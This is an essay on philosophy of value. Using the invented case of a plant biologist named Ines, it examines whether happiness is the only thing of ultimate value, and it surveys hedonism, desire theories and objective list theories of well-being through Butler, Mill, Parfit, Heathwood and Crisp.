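# Is Happiness the Only Thing of Ultimate Value? What People Aim At and What Makes Their Lives Go Well

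## What the question asks

Hedonism, one of the oldest theories of value, holds in its broadest form that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. On this view, everything else people prize, from money to friendship, is valuable only for the pleasure it brings or the pain it prevents. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, traces the view back to the Indian philosopher Cārvāka, around 600 BCE, and to the Greek Aristippus. Its best-known modern defenders were the British utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who thought that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, by which they meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Many philosophers now dismiss hedonism quickly, usually by citing Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. According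 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, dismissing hedonism so quickly is methodologically unsound.

Whether the hedonists were right is several questions, and an example helps to separate them. Suppose that Ines, a plant biologist, has an easy job at a seed company, likes her colleagues and is home by five. She leaves to spend eight years on a virus that ruins cassava crops, a problem she has cared about since she was a student. The project pays less, most of the experiments fail, she sleeps badly and she sees little of her friends. In the end she breeds a resistant plant. Suppose also that her life would have been more pleasant overall if she had stayed at the seed company, even counting her delight at the result, and that she knew this when she left.

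Ines mostly wants the project, though on a good many mornings she wants her old life back. Even on those mornings, she thinks the project is worthwhile. Whether it is good for her is a harder question. She may well say that she gave something up, and people don't usually talk that way when they think they are better off. The project probably makes the world better, since farmers who have never heard of her now eat better. But if the virus had died out by itself in her second year and nobody had noticed, she would have gone on wanting the project and thinking it worthwhile, and the world would have gained little or nothing from her work.

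In *Happiness and Well-Being*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood describes a similar case. Korva, a student, loves meat but has come to believe that buying it from factory farms is wrong, and Heathwood stipulates that she is right. If she gives meat up, she enjoys her meals less, grows apart from friends who tease her, and becomes somewhat less healthy. If she keeps buying it, she feels good about herself and rarely thinks about the matter again. Heathwood assumes his readers will agree that continuing to buy meat is better for Korva, but that giving it up is the morally better life. He leaves open which she should choose. He adds that a life can also be meaningful, or show excellence at something difficult, in ways that make it somewhat worse for the person who lives it.

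### Good in itself, and good for someone

Ines's salary is good because of what it buys. Philosophers call this instrumental value, and they contrast it with ultimate value (also "final" or "intrinsic" value), which a thing has for its own sake. To tell them apart, Heathwood suggests imagining that someone gets the thing without what usually comes with it. For example, a lottery winner immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment, a person with no teeth visits the dentist twice a year, or someone who wants to be left alone gets a hug. In each case the benefit seems to vanish, so the win, the visit and the hug were not the ultimate goods. The test is harder to apply to Ines's project. If it produced no pleasure and no extra cassava, but she still came to understand the virus, would she have gained something? People disagree, and much of the dispute over hedonism is about cases like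 this.

Well-being, or welfare, is what is ultimately good *for* a person. It is one kind of value among others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a good quality but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but whether giving was good for the giver remains an open question. Well-being can also be negative. A life of unending agony is worse for the person living it than no life at all.

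The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for" adds nothing to "good". If I call a pleasure "my own good", he thought, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. The encyclopedia objects that Moore assumed what he had to prove, that plain "good" is the only notion anyone needs for judgements of value. There is also a practical reason to keep both notions, since using them can lead to different judgements of the same event. Heathwood points out that when someone who thoroughly deserves bad luck has good luck instead, his life goes better, but the world may be no better.

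### Three doctrines with one name

Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and want other things merely as means to these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates it from the weaker claim that pleasure and pain often influence behaviour, which hardly anyone disputes. A psychological hedonist has to deny that anyone is quite like Ines, and say that if she chose the project, at some level she must have expected it to please her more.

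Hedonism about well-being is the claim that only pleasant experience is good for a person in itself, and only unpleasant experience is bad for a person in itself. Someone who holds this view can accept the story of Ines exactly as told and conclude that she made herself worse off.

Hedonism about value is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, for anyone or for the world. The part about what is good for anyone is hedonism about well-being. Heathwood calls the part about the world hedonism about impersonal value, and it has to be judged separately.

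Bentham conflated motive and value in the opening lines of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, where he made pleasure and pain the masters both of what people do and of what they ought to do. Even if psychological hedonism is true, concluding that only pleasure is good for a person requires the further premise that only what a person desires for its own sake is good for her. As Heathwood observes, this premise is itself a rival theory of well-being, on which desire confers the benefit, so a hedonist who relies on it has given up hedonism as the basic account. An argument for hedonism about the world needs a similar premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* gives a version that assumes all and only the basic objects of our motives have value, which is at least as contentious as the conclusion.

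The inference from benefit to motive also fails. Pleasure could be the only thing that benefits people even if they wanted many other things. Mill, a hedonist, thought that some people enjoy life most when they aim at something other than enjoyment.

Hedonism about well-being also doesn't settle what makes the world better. In 1930 the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two universes with the same totals of pleasure, pain, virtue and vice. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable; in the other, the reverse is true. Ross thought the just universe much better. Someone could agree with him and still believe that only pleasure benefits anyone in either universe. Conversely, someone who agrees with Moore that "good for" is empty could hold that pleasure is the only good thing in the world and have no view about well-being.

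### The two claims

Happiness is the only thing of ultimate value if two claims are both true. The first, hedonism about well-being, is that only happiness is good for a person in itself. The second, welfarism, is that only what is good for someone has ultimate value. If either claim is false, the answer to the question is no.

Hedonism about well-being and welfarism are separate commitments. Ross's universes show how someone might accept hedonism about well-being but reject welfarism, because she thinks that justice matters beyond what it does for anyone. It is just as coherent to accept welfarism and reject hedonism. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that the goodness or badness of anything derives ultimately from its contribution to human life and its quality. Extended to animals, this view is close to welfarism, but it leaves open whether the quality of a life depends on pleasure,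 on knowledge and friendship, or on something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), a short guide from a research organisation that studies how to raise well-being, likewise separates the question of what well-being consists in from the question of whether it is the only intrinsic good.

Neither claim implies egoism, the view that a person should look after her own happiness first, so a hedonist can reject egoism. A hedonist who is also a welfarist may approve of what Ines did, because the farmers gained much more happiness than she lost. As it stands, then, her story is not a counterexample to hedonism. To make it one, a critic has to argue either that Ines herself was better off on the project or that the project was worth doing even apart from anyone's well-being.

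### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into the three families that Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, set out.

Hedonists think Ines's life went worse for her by the amount of enjoyment she gave up. In Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration, not its source. Mill added quality, so an hour of intellectual pleasure could be worth more than an equally intense hour of bodily pleasure, though critics doubt that this is still hedonism. The verdict on Ines also depends on what pleasure is. If it is one distinctive feeling, her eight years contained less of it than the seed company offered. Parfit describes a variant, Preference-Hedonism, which ranks experiences by how much the person wants them while having them. His example, borrowed from the philosopher James Griffin, is Freud,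 who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to confused euphoria. On this variant, Freud was better off without the painkillers, and Ines might be better off too if she preferred the experience of hard thinking and not just the resistant plant.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, or would want if well informed. The view is popular largely because of economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which choices can reveal. It favours Ines's decision, but she wanted both the project and, on bad mornings, to be back at the seed company, so the theorist must decide how to count these desires. Parfit thinks it more plausible to go by her preferences about her life as a whole than to add up every passing wish. He also thinks that only desires about her own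 life should count, since a stranger's recovery does not benefit everyone who once wished him well. So the farmers' harvests do not in themselves benefit Ines, but being the person who beat the virus does, even if the proof comes after her death. If she had failed, she would have lost the pleasant life and got nothing she wanted in return.

On an objective list theory, several things benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, and being a good parent as good things, and being deceived and being deprived of liberty as bad ones. Ines gained in knowledge and in the use of her abilities. If friendship is also on the list, she lost something good too, and the list alone doesn't settle how to weigh that loss against her gains. Objective list theorists disagree with desire theorists partly about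 the order of explanation, and they could do so even if they agreed about what is good and bad for people in every actual life. A desire theorist says that being deceived is bad for Ines because she doesn't want it, while an objective list theorist says that she doesn't want it because it is bad for her.

### What "happiness" means

So far "happiness" has meant the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, as it did for Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick. Everyday usage varies more. The Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025) reports that about two thirds of people use the word for an emotional state, such as being cheerful or relaxed, and the other third use it for well-being. The claim that only happiness is good for a person is open to dispute only if happiness is a state of mind, because if the word means well-being, the claim is true by definition.

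Calling someone happy in the well-being sense is also a value judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) illustrates this with Genghis Khan. One person calls his life happy because he got what he wanted, and another denies it because a life of evildoing is a poor one, though they may agree about his moods. Psychologists who report that people in Utah are happier than people in New York, by contrast, are describing states of mind, which does not commit them to the view that Utahans are better off.

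Philosophers who treat happiness as a state of mind disagree about what that state is. Besides the pleasure view, there is the life satisfaction view, on which being happy means having a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole, and the emotional state view, on which happiness is a broad condition, roughly the opposite of depression or anxiety. The philosopher Daniel Haybron objects that the pleasure view counts too much as happiness, since enjoying a cracker is pleasant but need not make anyone happier. A problem for the life satisfaction view is the case of a cancer patient who feels more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis because he now values fortitude and gratitude. He also believes, without confusion, that he is worse off.

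Survey researchers can measure more than one of these. Some ask people to rate their lives overall. Others use experience sampling, prompting people at random moments of the day to report how they feel, which Heathwood considers the better guide if happiness is pleasure. Ines, in her sixth year, might well rate her satisfaction with her life at nine out of ten, yet report when prompted on a Tuesday afternoon that she is tired and worried about a contaminated sample. The two measures also differ in actual data. The Happier Lives Institute notes that a high income has a larger effect on life satisfaction than on momentary feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Happiness*, studies of feeling called "hedonistic" mostly track moods and emotions, with less attention to sensory pleasures and pains. This report uses "happiness" in the utilitarians' sense, unless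 a study measured something else.

### How evidence can bear on value

If a survey found that nine people in ten thought Ines would have been better off at the seed company, a hedonist would still need further argument, because the nine might be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about free will, noting that even universal belief in it would be rather weak support for its existence. Every theory of well-being ultimately rests on reflective judgement, even if it draws on empirical findings, but evidence can test some steps in the arguments for and against these theories. Conceptual argument can expose a missing premise, as it did with Bentham's move from motives to value. In an imagined life the facts are stipulated, so readers can judge one difference at a time, if they manage to hold the rest steady. Surveys of such judgements can check whether a reaction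 that philosophers report as obvious is widely shared, and whether it shifts with details that ought to make no difference. If it does shift, it deserves less trust. Surveys of choices provide evidence of what people care about, though people may knowingly choose against their own good, as Ines perhaps did. Experiments on wanting and enjoying bear most directly on psychological hedonism. They also bear on how well people can predict what they will enjoy, and so on how much weight to give their opinion of a life they have never lived.

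## Whether a person's aims settle what is good for her

Bentham's argument from motive to value needed both psychological hedonism and the missing premise about desire and benefit. Many people who reject hedonism accept that premise, so critics have often attacked psychological hedonism instead. The best-known attack comes from Joseph Butler, an English clergyman who preached in London in the 1720s.

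### Butler's argument from food and stones

Butler thought that everyone has a general desire for her own happiness, which he called self-love, and also many particular desires, for such things as food, honour, revenge or a friend's good. The particular desires, he argued, are for the things themselves. A hungry person enjoys eating bread and would not enjoy swallowing a stone. The reason, according to Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, is that she has an appetite for food and none for stones. In steps:

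1. Some things please a person only because she already wanted them.
2. In those cases the pleasure depends on the desire.
3. So in those cases she wants the thing itself, and not just the pleasure of getting it.

Ines's delight in her resistant cassava looks like a case of this. If she had never cared about the virus, the plant would have pleased her about as much as any other potted plant.

Philosophers long treated Butler's argument as a refutation of psychological hedonism. Sober (1992) objects that its premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Even if the pleasure comes after the desire, the *expectation* of pleasure can come before the desire and produce it. Ines might have watched other plant breeders celebrate, expected to feel the same, and come to want a resistant plant for that reason.

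The version of the argument that the Scottish judge Lord Kames published in 1751 does not close the gap. Kames claimed that nobody can expect pleasure from a good deed until she wants to do it. But as Tilley (2018) points out in *Butler's Stone*, people can expect pleasure from things they don't yet want, because someone they trust recommends them or because similar things have pleased them before. Tilley concludes that the argument does not refute psychological hedonism, though he thinks it blocks a tempting inference in favour of it. People notice that getting what they want usually pleases them, and conclude that pleasure must have been their aim. If Butler is right about where such pleasure comes from, they would feel it whatever the desire was for, so feeling it is little evidence of what they were aiming at.

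Some hedonists might fall back on the view that every desire, whatever its apparent object, is really a desire for pleasure. Tilley thinks that Butler can't refute them without assuming what they deny, though he also finds it hard to name anyone who has clearly defended the view in print. In conversation, people often argue more loosely that Ines acts from self-love because the desire is her own and satisfying it pleases her. Butler answered that if this is enough for self-love, no creature could act from anything else. We would then need new words for the difference between someone who coolly works out her own advantage and someone who knowingly ruins himself for revenge or for a friend.

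So Butler removes one of the usual reasons for believing psychological hedonism, but he does not refute it as a hypothesis about causes. Experiments on wanting without liking can help test that hypothesis.

### Mill's proof

Bentham and Mill both accepted psychological hedonism, as Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, notes, while Sidgwick rejected it and remained a hedonist about value. Mill relied on it in the most notorious argument in the literature. Its starting point, which Mill, in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, sets out, is a comparison with sight. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

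1. The only proof that a thing is visible is that people see it, and likewise the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires her own happiness.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to her, and the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together.
4. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and its parts.
5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

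The standard objection, from Moore, is that "visible" means *able* to be seen but "desirable" means *worth* desiring, and people desire many things that are not worth desiring. Critics also object to the step from each person's happiness to everyone's. Even if each person's happiness is good for her, it doesn't follow that the total happiness is good for anyone, or that anyone has a reason to pursue it.

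On a more charitable reading, Mill means only that desire is evidence of value. Sight sometimes misleads, but nobody could find out that anything was visible unless someone looked. Similarly, evidence about value may have to begin with desires, even if some of them are mistaken. On this reading, Mill does not confuse "desired" with "worth desiring". His remark about the general happiness may not be a mistake either, if he means only that when each person's happiness is a good, the sum of them is a good too.

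This reading makes Mill's first step defensible but his conclusion harder to support. If desire is evidence of value, it is evidence for the value of everything people desire. Ines's wish for a resistant plant is then evidence that the plant is valuable, just as her wish for a good night's sleep is evidence that comfort is. Mill's argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that people desire nothing but happiness and its parts. He defended this claim by saying that things like virtue and music, which people may first want as means, can become parts of their happiness. If virtue itself is a part of happiness, then happiness is not just pleasure, and the conclusion isn't hedonism. If the part is only the *enjoyment* of virtue, Mill has to show that people want the enjoyment and not the virtue, which is what Butler and the psychological hedonists disagreed about.

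Sumner suggests that the utilitarians started from welfarism and arrived at hedonism by argument. He reconstructs their reasoning as follows: only individual welfare is desirable as an end, welfare consists in happiness, happiness consists in pleasure, and so only pleasure is desirable as an end. Someone could accept the first premise, keep Mill's respect for what people actually want, and conclude that welfare consists in getting what one wants.

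### Desire theory, and desires based on error

Desire theory is appealing because it doesn't impose a good on anyone. If a philosopher tells Ines that she is better off for having learned some Latin, which she never wanted and didn't enjoy, she may reasonably ask in what sense the benefit is hers. Peter Railton, an American philosopher, argued in 1986 that a person's good must be something she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, since otherwise it would be alien to her. Hedonism partly meets this demand, because people generally like pleasure, but desire theory also allows for the person who would rather have something other than pleasure.

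On the simplest desire theory, a person is better off to the extent that her present desires are fulfilled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an adolescent whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. Nobody thinks that pulling it is best for him. The natural fix is to count a person's desires over his whole life, but some of those may rest on ignorance. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, an orphan raised in a monastery can stay a monk or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay because he has no idea what the other lives are like, and one of them could easily be better for him.

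Many desire theorists turn to the desires a person would have if she were better informed. Richard Brandt counted desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want water.

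This works well for milk, where the actual Lonnie already wants to feel better and is mistaken only about the means. It is less convincing when information would change what someone cares about. Suppose that a fully informed Ines would love opera, but the actual Ines is bored by it. If a ticket counts as benefiting her anyway, the theory loses its main attraction, because it imposes tastes on her that she doesn't have. The encyclopedia's entry avoids this by requiring that the person actually have the desire, and classes any theory without that requirement as an objective list theory that uses desires only to find out what is on the list. David Sobel raised another objection to the well-informed adviser in 1994. He argued that no single person could hold in mind what all her possible lives would be like from the inside, since some of them depend on not knowing what the others are like.

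Information may not remove strange desires either. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. Others think the theory is flawed if it implies this even when she gets nothing from counting beyond having counted more grass.

These cases reflect Aristotle's older objection that we desire things because we think them good, not the other way round. If Ines were asked why beating the virus matters, she would talk about cassava and hungry people, not about wanting to beat it. If Aristotle is right, desire may still be evidence of value, as on the charitable reading of Mill, but it does not make things valuable. A desire theorist can reply that the cassava explains why the project is good for the farmers, but only Ines's caring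 about the project explains why its success would be good for *her*.

### The addict and the stranger

Judging a life by adding up satisfied desires creates a separate problem. Parfit imagined offering to inject someone with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, she will wake with a very strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, but an hour without the drug would be agony. She will always have plenty of it. Since she now satisfies an additional strong desire every day, a theory that just adds up satisfied desires implies that the injection makes her life better. Parfit therefore preferred to go by what people want for their lives as a whole, since most people don't want to be addicts, even with a guaranteed supply.

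In Parfit's other famous case, you are on a train and meet a stranger with a disease that is probably fatal. You feel for him and strongly want him to recover, but you never see him again and forget that you met. Years later he recovers, and you never hear of it. If getting what you want is always good for you, his recovery made your life go better. That is hard to believe, even though your desire involved no mistake and no compulsion.

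Parfit's solution was to count only desires about one's own life. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, objects that this excludes too much. If someone wants above all for her team to win, its winning seems good for her, even though she isn't on the team. It is also unclear which desires are about one's own life. One proposal counts a desire if the person herself is part of what she wants. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, objects with the example of my desire that I help you learn to ride a bike. I am part of what I want, but if I have to buy you the bike at great expense, fulfilling this desire may not benefit me as much as fulfilling an equally strong desire for something for myself.

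Some people will think that success can be good for a person even if she never learns of it. Parfit thought it would be bad for him to be an unsuccessful parent even if he never found out. Mariqueo-Russell imagines a parent, before telecommunications, whose child sails away for good and never writes, and who hopes for decades that the child is living well. Mariqueo-Russell finds it intuitive that the parent's life goes better if the hope comes true. A desire theorist can agree, because the child's life is closely connected to the parent's own aims, unlike the life of the man on the train. A hedonist has to deny that the child's living well makes any difference to how well the parent's life goes if the parent never learns of it.

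### Whether self-sacrifice is possible

Ines thinks she gave something up. In 1980 the philosopher Mark Overvold argued that desire theory makes this impossible:

1. When a person acts voluntarily and knows the facts, she does what she most wants to do.
2. If desire theory is true, doing what she most wants is best for her.
3. An act is a self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary and she correctly expects some alternative to be better for her.
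4. So if desire theory is true, no informed act is a self-sacrifice.

Overvold's example was a father who kills himself so that the life insurance will pay for his children's education. Stephen Darwall described Sheila, who has a disease that will destroy her memory. A cheap medicine would cure her, but she prefers to spend the money on rebuilding a city ruined by war. Both seem to make themselves worse off, but the simple theory implies that neither does.

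One reply denies the second step. On this view, how well a person's life goes depends on how many desires she satisfies over her whole life, including desires she doesn't have yet. The father gives up all the satisfactions of his remaining years, and Sheila will later want many things that her illness prevents. Both act on what they want most now but lose out overall. This reply handles the dramatic cases better than the ordinary ones. Heathwood supposes that you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, and you give it up by claiming to be full. You crave the slice all evening, but you never wish you had taken it, because you think giving it up was right. You have lost almost no future satisfactions and got the outcome you preferred throughout, yet you still seem to have made a small sacrifice.

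Some desire theorists exclude all altruistic and moral desires. Sidgwick, when he discussed the theory, considered only what a person desires for himself. But a grandmother who longs for her grandson to recover seems to benefit when he recovers, so excluding all such desires is too crude.

Heathwood proposes instead that "want" has two senses. In the first, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, so anyone who acts voluntarily wanted to do what she did. In the second, she wants what genuinely attracts her, what she looks forward to or is enthusiastic about. The philosopher Justin Gosling described a man who longs to go for a country walk, gets a note from a depressed acquaintance who relies on him, and visits him with a sinking heart. He will say he didn't want to go at all, but he chose to go when he could have stayed away, so in the first sense he must have wanted to. Heathwood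 thinks only genuine attraction counts towards well-being.

This has plausible implications for several of the hard cases. You lost out over the slice of pizza because it attracted you and your friend's eating it did not. A smoker who resists his cravings for a month gets what he most wants, in the behavioural sense, at every moment, but his month still goes badly because cigarettes are what attract him. Parfit's addict gains nothing if she takes her dose without any enthusiasm. If the drug does appeal to her every morning and has no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that she benefits, and compares her to someone who has discovered a new food or hobby.

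The distinction also fits Ines fairly well. On most mornings the project attracts her, but on the others the seed company does, and she goes to the greenhouse because she thinks she should. So her sacrifice is real, and its size depends partly on how many of those other mornings there were.

But Ines also sleeps badly, and exhaustion dulls enthusiasm. Mariqueo-Russell finds it hard to believe that a desire stops mattering to someone's well-being whenever she is too tired to feel enthusiastic about it, and he raises the same worry about mild anhedonia, a loss of interest or enjoyment. He adds that some sacrifices are enthusiastic, since a parent who throws herself in front of danger to save her children may want nothing more, in every sense of the word. His own solution is to deny the first step of Overvold's argument, that people do what they most want. A weaker desire sometimes moves a person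 more than a stronger one, as seems to happen when someone orders another drink while knowing that she would rather be fresh in the morning. Someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution may likewise be acting on the weaker of her desires.

Either solution makes self-sacrifice possible. But if people can choose what doesn't attract them, or act on their weaker desires, their choices are a less reliable guide to what is good for them than economists had hoped.

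Heathwood's version also brings the desire theory close to hedonism. He holds that when someone is genuinely attracted to something and believes that she has it, she thereby takes pleasure in it. If a desire theorist handled the case of the stranger on the train by requiring that a person *know* her desire has come true, every benefit would involve a pleasure, and the parent whose child never writes would gain nothing from the child's good life. Without that requirement, the parent gains, but the theorist needs another way to exclude the stranger. The desire theory and hedonism still differ over people who are pleased because they have been deceived, and we can test that difference more directly with imagined lives.

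### Scanlon on how people deliberate

All of these theories assume that there is such a thing as a person's overall good, and that it matters to what she should do. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon challenged this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that people seldom think about their own well-being when deciding what to do. If someone says she listens to Alison Krauss because she enjoys the music, she has given her reason, and it would be odd to add that the enjoyment contributes to her well-being. Scanlon did think that success in one's rational aims and good personal relations make a life better, but he doubted that any theory could explain what unites such goods or how to weigh them against each other. He also doubted that people experience gains in one part of their lives as making up for losses in another, since giving up present comfort for future health still feels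 like a sacrifice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the extra remark about well-being sounds odd only because everyone already knows that enjoyment makes a life better. It wouldn't sound odd in an argument with an ascetic. Some decisions also seem to call for the general notion of well-being. Someone considering a well-paid job far from her friends and family has to compare quite different goods in her own life. So does someone who could achieve something significant but would have to spend several uncomfortable years doing it, which is roughly the choice Ines faced.

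Even if Scanlon is right about how people usually think, some things may still be good for them, just as lunch affects people's blood pressure though they rarely think about it when they choose what to eat. But their aims would be weaker evidence about well-being than desire theorists and Mill supposed. If Ines left the seed company because the virus mattered, and never asked whether she would be better off, her choice shows what she thought worth doing but not what she thought was good for her. Hedonism's critics also can't show that something besides pleasure benefits people merely by pointing out that people pursue it.

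### The paradox of hedonism

Hedonists have their own reason to separate what is good from what people should aim at. Butler argued that too much concern for one's own happiness defeats itself, and the argument follows from his view of pleasure:

1. Happiness consists in satisfying particular desires, for things other than happiness.
2. A person who cared only about her own happiness would have no such desires.
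3. So she would have no happiness.

This claim is too strong as it stands. Tilley gives the examples of a cool breeze or a colourful sunset, which can please someone who didn't want anything of the kind. A person with no other aims might still enjoy the weather, but she would miss the pleasures of winning a game she cared about winning or seeing a friend do well, and pleasures like these make up a large part of most happy lives.

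Butler also made a more modest claim about attention. "Disengagement is absolutely necessary to enjoyment," he wrote, and someone preoccupied with her own interest may overlook pleasures that other people are free to notice. He compared her to a parent whose excessive fondness does the child no good. He still thought a moderate concern for one's own happiness was useful, because it prompts people to seek the things they will enjoy. Psychologists have used experiments on the pursuit of happiness to study how much concern is too much.

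None of this counts against hedonism as a theory of well-being. The argument treats it as a failure that the person who chases happiness ends up with less of it, and a hedonist can agree. She can consistently say that happiness is the only thing good for Ines and advise her to think about cassava, just as she can tell an insomniac that he needs sleep and should stop trying so hard to get it.

Hedonists can also use the paradox in their defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people probably get more pleasure from reading or playing games if they believe these activities are valuable apart from the pleasure. If so, hedonism itself gives people a reason to believe that other things matter, and this common belief is weaker evidence against hedonism than it seems. But this is a reason to discount the belief only if people hold it because of the pleasure it brings, and they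 might hold it because it is true. An objective list theorist can accept the paradox too, since friendship may be both valuable in itself and more enjoyable for people who believe that it is.

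## Arguments that only pleasure benefits a person

If people's aims don't establish hedonism about well-being, its defenders need arguments about benefit itself. Hardly anyone denies that pleasure is good for people, so they start from a strong position. In *Hedonism*, Gregory (2015) points out that torture, depression and headaches are bad for us, and that the natural explanation is how they feel. He also finds it very hard to think of a time when someone's life was going well but she felt terrible. Hedonism also explains why nothing is good or bad for a car or a number, since neither feels anything. If we are unsure whether a lobster can be badly off, it is because we are unsure whether lobsters are conscious.

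Rival theories can explain some of this equally well, since cars have no friends, knowledge or desires either. The agreement is only that pleasure is *one* of the things that benefit people. As Heathwood observes, arguing for hedonism therefore requires arguing against the value of everything else.

### Benefits nobody notices

Gregory imagines that his brother has moved to Australia and that they can't contact each other. In a single day the brother enjoys a party, breaks his arm, gets relief from the pain, hears that he is dying of cancer, and then hears that the doctors can cure it. If family ties or fulfilled wishes benefit people whether or not they know about them, then Gregory's own life has been getting better and worse all day without his noticing. Many people find this very hard to believe. Their reaction reflects the experience requirement, which holds that nothing can affect how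 well off a person is unless it affects her experience.

Some hedonists go further and try to show that it is incoherent to deny the requirement:

1. Something contributes to your well-being only if it is good for you.
2. Something can be good for you only if you experience it as good.
3. So something contributes to your well-being only if you experience it as good.

Gregory thinks this argument depends on an ambiguity in "good for you". The phrase can mean "contributes to your well-being". Step 1 is then obviously true, but step 2 is so close to hedonism that nobody who doubts hedonism will accept it. It can also mean "good from your point of view", as in "true for you". Step 2 may sound plausible in that sense, but the argument then needs the claim that things can seem good to you only if they make you feel good. That claim is doubtful, because people value many things besides their own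 well-being. For example, a good cassava harvest in a village Ines will never hear about is still good from her point of view.

Without this argument, the experience requirement rests on cases like the brother's, and Mariqueo-Russell's case of the parent whose child never writes counts against the requirement. A hope that lasts for decades may matter more to a life than one day's ups and downs, but a hedonist must judge both cases the same way.

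Even if the requirement is true, it doesn't establish hedonism. Someone might think that beating the virus benefits Ines only once she knows about it. This view satisfies the requirement, but on it the success itself benefits her, not just her delight in it. To exclude this view, a hedonist needs the stronger claim that two people whose experiences are exactly alike must be equally well off. Nozick designed the experience machine to test that claim.

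### Why friendship and success are good

Hedonists agree that friendship, knowledge, achievement and the appreciation of beauty tend to make lives better, but they think this is because people enjoy them. We can test this explanation by imagining someone who has these goods without the enjoyment. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) describes a woman called R who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances, has the virtues and runs her own life, but neither enjoys any of it nor suffers. Perhaps she acts from duty. Crisp doubts that her life has any value for her.

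Theories other than hedonism can also explain why her life seems bleak. Someone who takes no pleasure in her novel is probably not attracted to it either, so a desire theorist who counts only genuine attraction will also conclude that she gains nothing. An objective list theorist can say that people benefit from the combination of an achievement and the enjoyment of it. Crisp asks why, if the achievement contributes something alongside the enjoyment, it can't contribute on its own. But parts can matter together without mattering separately, just as a joke's set-up and punchline are funny only together.

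Critics can also reverse the hedonist's explanation and say that people enjoy friendship and success because these things are good. Suppose Ines learned that a colleague had secretly swapped her cassava for a resistant plant from another laboratory. Her delight would vanish, because it came from believing she had beaten the virus, which she thought worth doing. A hedonist can accept this and still deny that the success benefited her. To be delighted, Ines has to think that her work is good, but she needn't think that it is good *for her*. Crisp similarly allows that the wit in Jane Austen's novels has aesthetic value and that readers enjoy it for that reason, but he insists that only the enjoyment makes them better off.

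Hedonism also fits Railton's thought that a person's good must not be alien to her, but a theory can respect this thought without being hedonistic. Pallies (2025) argues in *A Hedonic Subjectivism* that when people take pleasure in something, the thing itself is good for them, in addition to the pleasure. One of his examples is Newbie, a violinist who is thrilled to play at a party and would love to have everyone's attention. She is so absorbed in the music that she never finds out whether anyone listened. Pallies thinks she was better off if they did, but a hedonist has to disagree, because the evening felt the same to her either way.

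Hedonists still need to explain why so many people think that friendship is good in itself. One explanation is that people easily mistake a very reliable means to pleasure for an end. But if people generally enjoy what is good for them, pleasure is a reliable sign of benefit, and hedonists may have mistaken that sign for the benefit itself.

### Sidgwick's appeal to reflection

Sidgwick rejected the argument from motives and asked his readers to reflect on what is ultimately desirable. He expected them to agree that only conscious experiences are good or bad in themselves, and that the good ones are pleasures and the bad ones pains, according to *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016) by Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, utilitarians who have defended much of Sidgwick's ethics. Besides relying on his own reflection, Sidgwick wanted to compare the ordinary judgements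 of mankind, as Kahane (2014) notes in *Evolution and Impartiality*.

Most people seem to value knowledge and virtue as well as pleasure. Crisp, drawing on Sidgwick, gives a hedonist two replies. First, people tend to enjoy exercising their minds and their virtues, so knowledge and virtue rarely come without pleasure. Second, people often get less pleasure when they aim at it directly (the paradox of hedonism), so a hedonist can treat "seek knowledge" as a good practical rule, as a utilitarian treats "don't lie".

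These replies show that hedonism can accommodate ordinary judgements, but not that reflection leads to hedonism. Ross and Moore reflected as carefully as Sidgwick and disagreed with him. Crisp concedes that many people would probably rank their accomplishments, character and understanding well above their enjoyments, but suggests they might be less sure if they took a wider view. Writing *War and Peace* is a small thing compared with creating a universe, and if everyone were as clever as Einstein, perhaps nobody would think it especially valuable to do physics at his level. Crisp thinks enjoyment doesn't depend on such comparisons.

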